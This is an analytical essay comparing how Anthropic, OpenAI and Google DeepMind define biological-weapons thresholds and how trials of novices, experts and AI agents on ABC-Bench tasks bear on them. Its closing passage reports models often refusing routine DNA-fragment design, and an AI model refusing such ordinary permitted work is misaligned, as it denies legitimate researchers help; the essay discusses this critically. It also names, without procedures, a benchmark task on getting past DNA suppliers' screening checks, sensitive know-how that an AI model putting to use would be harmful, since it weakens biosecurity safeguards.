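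The novel-weapons threshold concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses it if the team could use the model to design and deploy a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and if the team would have needed to recruit a world-leading specialist to do so with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic suggests that there might be hundreds of such specialists.

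This threshold concerns whether the model can substitute for the specialist. Ideally, a trial would compare a team that has the model with an equally good team that has the specialist, and would include a third team with neither to confirm that the specialist was needed. A trial with novices would reveal little about this threshold. A model outscoring the baseliners in ABC-Bench would also reveal little, because they did not have to be among the world's few hundred best.

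Anthropic's biological threshold sets no limit on how long the model may take or how much it may cost, so a model that replaced a weapons specialist slowly and expensively would still cross it. That seems right, since a well-funded attacker might accept the expense. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research does limit cost, and counts a model as a substitute for the company's research staff only if its cost is competitive, meaning within a factor of five.

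### How a change of wording changed the comparison

Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", and describes the change as a clarification. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, the earlier wording focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support.

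The change in wording changes the evidence needed, whether or not that was the intention. A trial under the earlier wording could have compared expert-backed teams with and without AI and looked for a large gain. That is no longer enough, because the model now has to do the specialist's job. A model that doubled such a team's productivity but still left it needing the specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

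This distinction mattered two weeks later, in June 2026, when Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. The two findings are consistent, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing the member who is hardest to find. A reader would expect the model to have crossed the threshold after seeing only the first finding, or might conclude that it added little after seeing only the second.

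### The people in OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. A model reaches the High level if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

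The company defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. That excludes the English and film graduates who answered the written questions for Zhang and colleagues, and includes many people other researchers would call students. A trial with complete beginners could therefore underestimate how close a model is to the High level.

To meet OpenAI's High threshold, a model's help must go beyond what 2021 tools offered (a relative standard) and enable people to succeed (an absolute one). But OpenAI doesn't specify how many people, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the policy, points out that it is unclear whether the threshold means 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 100,000 people tried, 0.01% would be ten successes. That might be intolerable for a weapon that could kill thousands, but a success rate that low would be undetectable in any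 trial researchers could afford.

A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways. The first is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Researchers could investigate this by giving some experts AI and comparing them with experts who have none. The second is to complete the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat without human involvement, once someone connects the model to equipment. This second standard is absolute, so a demonstration would be enough to show that a model meets it, without a human comparison group.

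The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release at its High threshold, and at Critical it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. If a model crossed Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. OpenAI therefore has more to lose from mistakenly finding that a model has crossed its top threshold, and more reason to demand strong evidence first.

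| Threshold | Who is using the model | Standard | Comparison that could show it crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Relative | Science graduates with and without AI |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Absolute, if 2023 AI would not have been enough | A team with the model and a team with a leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant background | Both | Such people with AI and with 2021 tools, and how many succeed |
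| OpenAI, Critical (expert) | An expert | Absolute | Experts with and without AI on a new problem |
| OpenAI, Critical (autonomous) | Nobody | Absolute | None needed: the agent completes the work or it doesn't |

### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk, from tracked levels, which cover significant risks that may appear earlier. The company added tracked levels in April 2026 and has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It defines the critical levels by what a model can do, identifying the main routes to severe harm and then the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them.

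When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached a critical capability level, it also compares the model with other public ones, considering what they can do and how well their developers have protected them. The company reasons that if other models are as capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

In ABC-Bench, how much a model's release would add to what open-weight models already offer depends on the task. On the fragment task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94, while the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.76 and 0.75 and almost never refused. Somebody denied access to Gemini could therefore still get most of the same help from the open-weight models. On the dual-use task of getting past suppliers' checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78 and the open-weight models scored 0.57 and 0.44, so its release would add considerably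 more.

The argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer justified weak safeguards by pointing to the others, none would have a reason to improve. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them.

### One task and six comparisons

The fragment task from ABC-Bench is the best real example of how these standards work, because researchers have scored four groups on it. Novices with the internet scored 0.167, experts 0.33, novices with AI 0.778, and agents alone between 0.70 and 1.00. All the human participants had up to five hours. The novices' scores come from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues.

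The comparison between novices with and without AI is the most reliable, because it comes from a single trial. Comparing scores across the two studies is riskier, because the instructions may have differed. Liu and colleagues gave their experts an early version of the instructions and the agents a later one. The novices took part in 2025, before some of these agents existed, so they may have used either version or another one.

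The scoring may also differ. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit. Zhang and colleagues may have graded pass or fail, because their two averages are exactly what would result if seven of the nine people with AI and one of the six without it had succeeded. Partial credit could produce the same averages, though. For example, four perfect scores, four scores of 0.75 and one zero also average 0.778.

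If the novices were graded pass or fail, the matching figure for the experts is 0.08 rather than 0.33, because only one of the twelve gave a perfect answer. Novices with AI would then have scored about nine times as high as the experts instead of about 2.4 times, and novices with only the internet would have scored twice as high as the experts. Untrained people are unlikely to be better than biologists with doctorates at a standard laboratory design problem, so such a result would suggest that the two groups had done different versions of the task.

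The table uses the published scores and assumes that the versions and scoring were close enough to compare.

| Pair | Difference | Ratio | What the pair supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI / novices with internet | +0.61 | 4.7 | AI greatly improved novices' results on this task |
| Novices with AI / experts | +0.45 | 2.4 | With AI, novices did better than unaided experts under test conditions |
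| Agents / experts | +0.37 to +0.67 | 2.1 to 3.0 | Agents can do this task, and better than the average expert tested |
| Agents / novices with internet | +0.53 to +0.83 | 4.2 to 6.0 | Agents can do what most unaided novices cannot |
| Agents / novices with AI | −0.08 to +0.22 | 0.9 to 1.3 | Novices got roughly agent-level results out of AI |
| Experts / novices with internet | +0.16 | 2.0 | Training helped less than AI did |

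Only the top row measures uplift. If seven of nine people succeeded with AI and one of six succeeded without it, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time even if AI made no difference. The size of the gain is still very uncertain, because these results are compatible with true success rates from 40% to 97% with AI and from below 1% to 64% without it.

When a developer compares an agent with experts and draws conclusions about novices, it assumes that novices can get expert-level work out of the agent. On the task in the fifth row, they apparently could. Four of the eight agents scored higher than the novices with AI, and four scored lower. The assumption fails on other tasks, such as the molecular biology questions, where models alone scored about twice as high as the novices who used them.

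### What the fragment task says about the thresholds

The trial's participants are similar to the people described in Anthropic's known-weapons threshold. The novices on the fragment task had STEM backgrounds and could program, and AI clearly gave them significant help. They fit OpenAI's definition of a novice less well, because an engineering background is technical but may not be relevant. The control group used the 2025 internet without AI, which is a fair approximation of the tools available in 2021.

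But both companies' thresholds concern making a weapon, and designing fragments is one step in a much longer process. In the same trial, novices scored zero on getting past suppliers' checks, with and without AI. A project that depended on both steps would have failed every time in both groups, despite the large gain in designing fragments.

The task is almost irrelevant to Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which concerns work that only a few hundred people in the world could do. The task tests a standard method from the published literature, so a perfect score, like that of Claude Opus 4.6, shows that an agent has mastered a routine skill.

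None of the six comparisons measures how much AI helps experts, because no expert had access to it. They also don't show whether anyone could have joined the fragments in the lab, or whether the models made any dangerous project more likely to succeed.

Liu and colleagues argue that benchmarks need human baselines to show how much a new model adds to the abilities people can already get access to. Their own baseline can't show this, because nobody in it had a model to use. The trial by Zhang and colleagues measures this for novices.

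Liu and colleagues recommend different responses to high scores on different tasks. They suggest blocking help with getting past suppliers' checks for everybody, but offering help with fragment design and robot programming in tiers, depending on who the user is. The agents did better on those last two tasks, even though the recommendation for them is milder. Safeguards depend on what a skill is mostly used for, as well as how far an agent exceeds the experts.

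### How the comparisons entered real decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards in 2025, within about two months of each other, based on different comparisons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May, partly because of its small trials in which novices planned, with and without AI, how to acquire a bioweapon. These trials measured performance with AI relative to performance without it, in roughly the group of people that Anthropic's threshold describes.

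In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability as a precaution. Its system card refers to SecureBio's tasks, which have expert baselines, although the High level concerns novices.

Anthropic tested novices, the relevant group, but very few of them, while OpenAI's tests were easy to repeat but included no novices. Neither company's evidence showed that a novice could produce a weapon. Both companies acted because they could not rule it out, and OpenAI has since done the same with GPT-6 Astra.

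Anthropic now treats several models as past its known-weapons threshold, so its hardest decisions concern novel weapons, for which there is less evidence. Its trials with PhD-level biologists measure how much the model helps people who resemble the supporting members of the team in the threshold, but they don't include the world-leading specialist whom the model would have to replace. When those biologists still produce flawed plans with AI, Anthropic can reasonably conclude that the model isn't yet a substitute for the specialist. If they began producing sound plans, Anthropic would have to find out whether a specialist would have done any better.

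### When AI multiplies a tiny chance of success

A model can multiply someone's chance of success many times over and still leave it very low. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview gives a sense of how this could happen. Virology protocols by biologists with the previous model averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18, and protocols by those with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Suppose that a single failure ruins a protocol, and that all 18 failures are equally likely and independent of each other. The chance of a protocol with no failures would then be:

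previous model: (1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.03%

Mythos Preview: (1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.7%

The number of failures fell by about a third, while the chance of a flawless protocol rose 27-fold but stayed below 1%. The assumptions are crude, and real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would make flawless ones more common than this estimate. Still, the calculation shows that a modest change in a score can mean a large change in the chance of success, and that success may remain unlikely even after a large increase.

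It also shows why ratios from different trials mean different things. Anthropic's figure of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 is a ratio of average scores on a marking scheme. A doubled score could mean that the chance of success doubled, rose a hundredfold or stayed at zero. A developer that sets its threshold for concern at a ratio of 2.0 needs a way to convert scores into chances of success, and laboratory trials are the most direct way to establish that conversion.

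Whether a rise from 0.03% to 0.7% matters depends on how many people try and how much harm each success causes. OpenAI's policy covers harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At that scale, a rise of less than one percentage point could be serious if a few hundred capable people tried.

### When every model passes the expert bar

An expert baseline is most informative when some models fall below it. On the fragment task, all eight agents beat the experts' mean and median. This shows that the skill is widely available, but the comparison no longer distinguishes between the agents, so it can't identify which ones need stronger safeguards.

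The size of an agent's lead over humans doesn't help much in distinguishing uplift from dangerous capability. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96, while Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under stricter safeguards, scored 0.71. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.70. Refusals complicate the comparison, but nobody could tell from these scores which models Anthropic considered more dangerous.

Developers could raise the threshold to the best expert's score, but one expert scored perfectly on the fragment task, so no agent could exceed it. Using a harder task is usually better than raising the threshold. The dual-use task distinguishes the agents better, although half of them have no score because of refusals.

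A developer can also change the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model passes an alert threshold, the company investigates, and if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may update the alert threshold.

Raising the threshold is sensible if the original was too low, as many expert baselines now are. But a developer could raise it every time a model passed it and never act on the warning. Developers could guard against this by writing down in advance what evidence would justify a change. For the fragment task, such evidence might be a trial in which novices with a high-scoring agent did no better than a control group. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, so the warning would have been justified on that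 task.

### Why developers act on incomplete evidence, and what critics reply

OpenAI says it now releases models so often that it needs tests it can run at scale, supplemented by occasional deeper studies to check that those tests are still valid. Automated comparisons with a fixed expert baseline can run at that scale, unlike trials with people. But if the laboratory trials used to check the automated tests come a year or more apart, several generations of models can go through those tests before anyone learns whether the scores predict what people can do.

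Another reason for caution, according to Google DeepMind, is that outsiders may work harder than a model's testers did to get dangerous performance out of it. OpenAI adds that some harms may require strong safeguards even though they have never happened. Both are reasons to act before the evidence is complete, since people might use the model to cause harm before a comparison is conclusive.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it wants developers to make a strong overall argument for safety, ideally to outside bodies that decide whether the argument is good enough. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. xAI and OpenAI, for example, already draw opposite conclusions from scores above the expert baseline on the same virology test.

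Critics disagree about whether developers are too cautious or not cautious enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that developers run on their own servers, because small incidents would probably come first and the developer could then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for most misuse but weaker for biology, where the first serious incident could be an outbreak that withdrawing the model would not stop. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them.

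Zhang and colleagues argue that the burden of proof should fall on governments and developers, who should either show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or put substantially stronger safeguards in place before making it widely available. On this view, an incomplete comparison is itself a reason to restrict a model.

Showing that a model provides no uplift would take far larger trials than anyone has run. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant gain but could not rule out a substantial one. A developer required to show no uplift would have to restrict nearly every capable model, whatever the evidence showed.

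Restrictions can also get in the way of ordinary research. In ABC-Bench, several models often refused to design DNA fragments, which is routine work for many biologists. Refusing this task would probably inconvenience legitimate researchers more than it would hinder an attacker, who could switch to an open-weight model. The case for refusing is stronger for the task of getting past suppliers' checks, which has fewer legitimate uses and on which the open-weight models scored lower.
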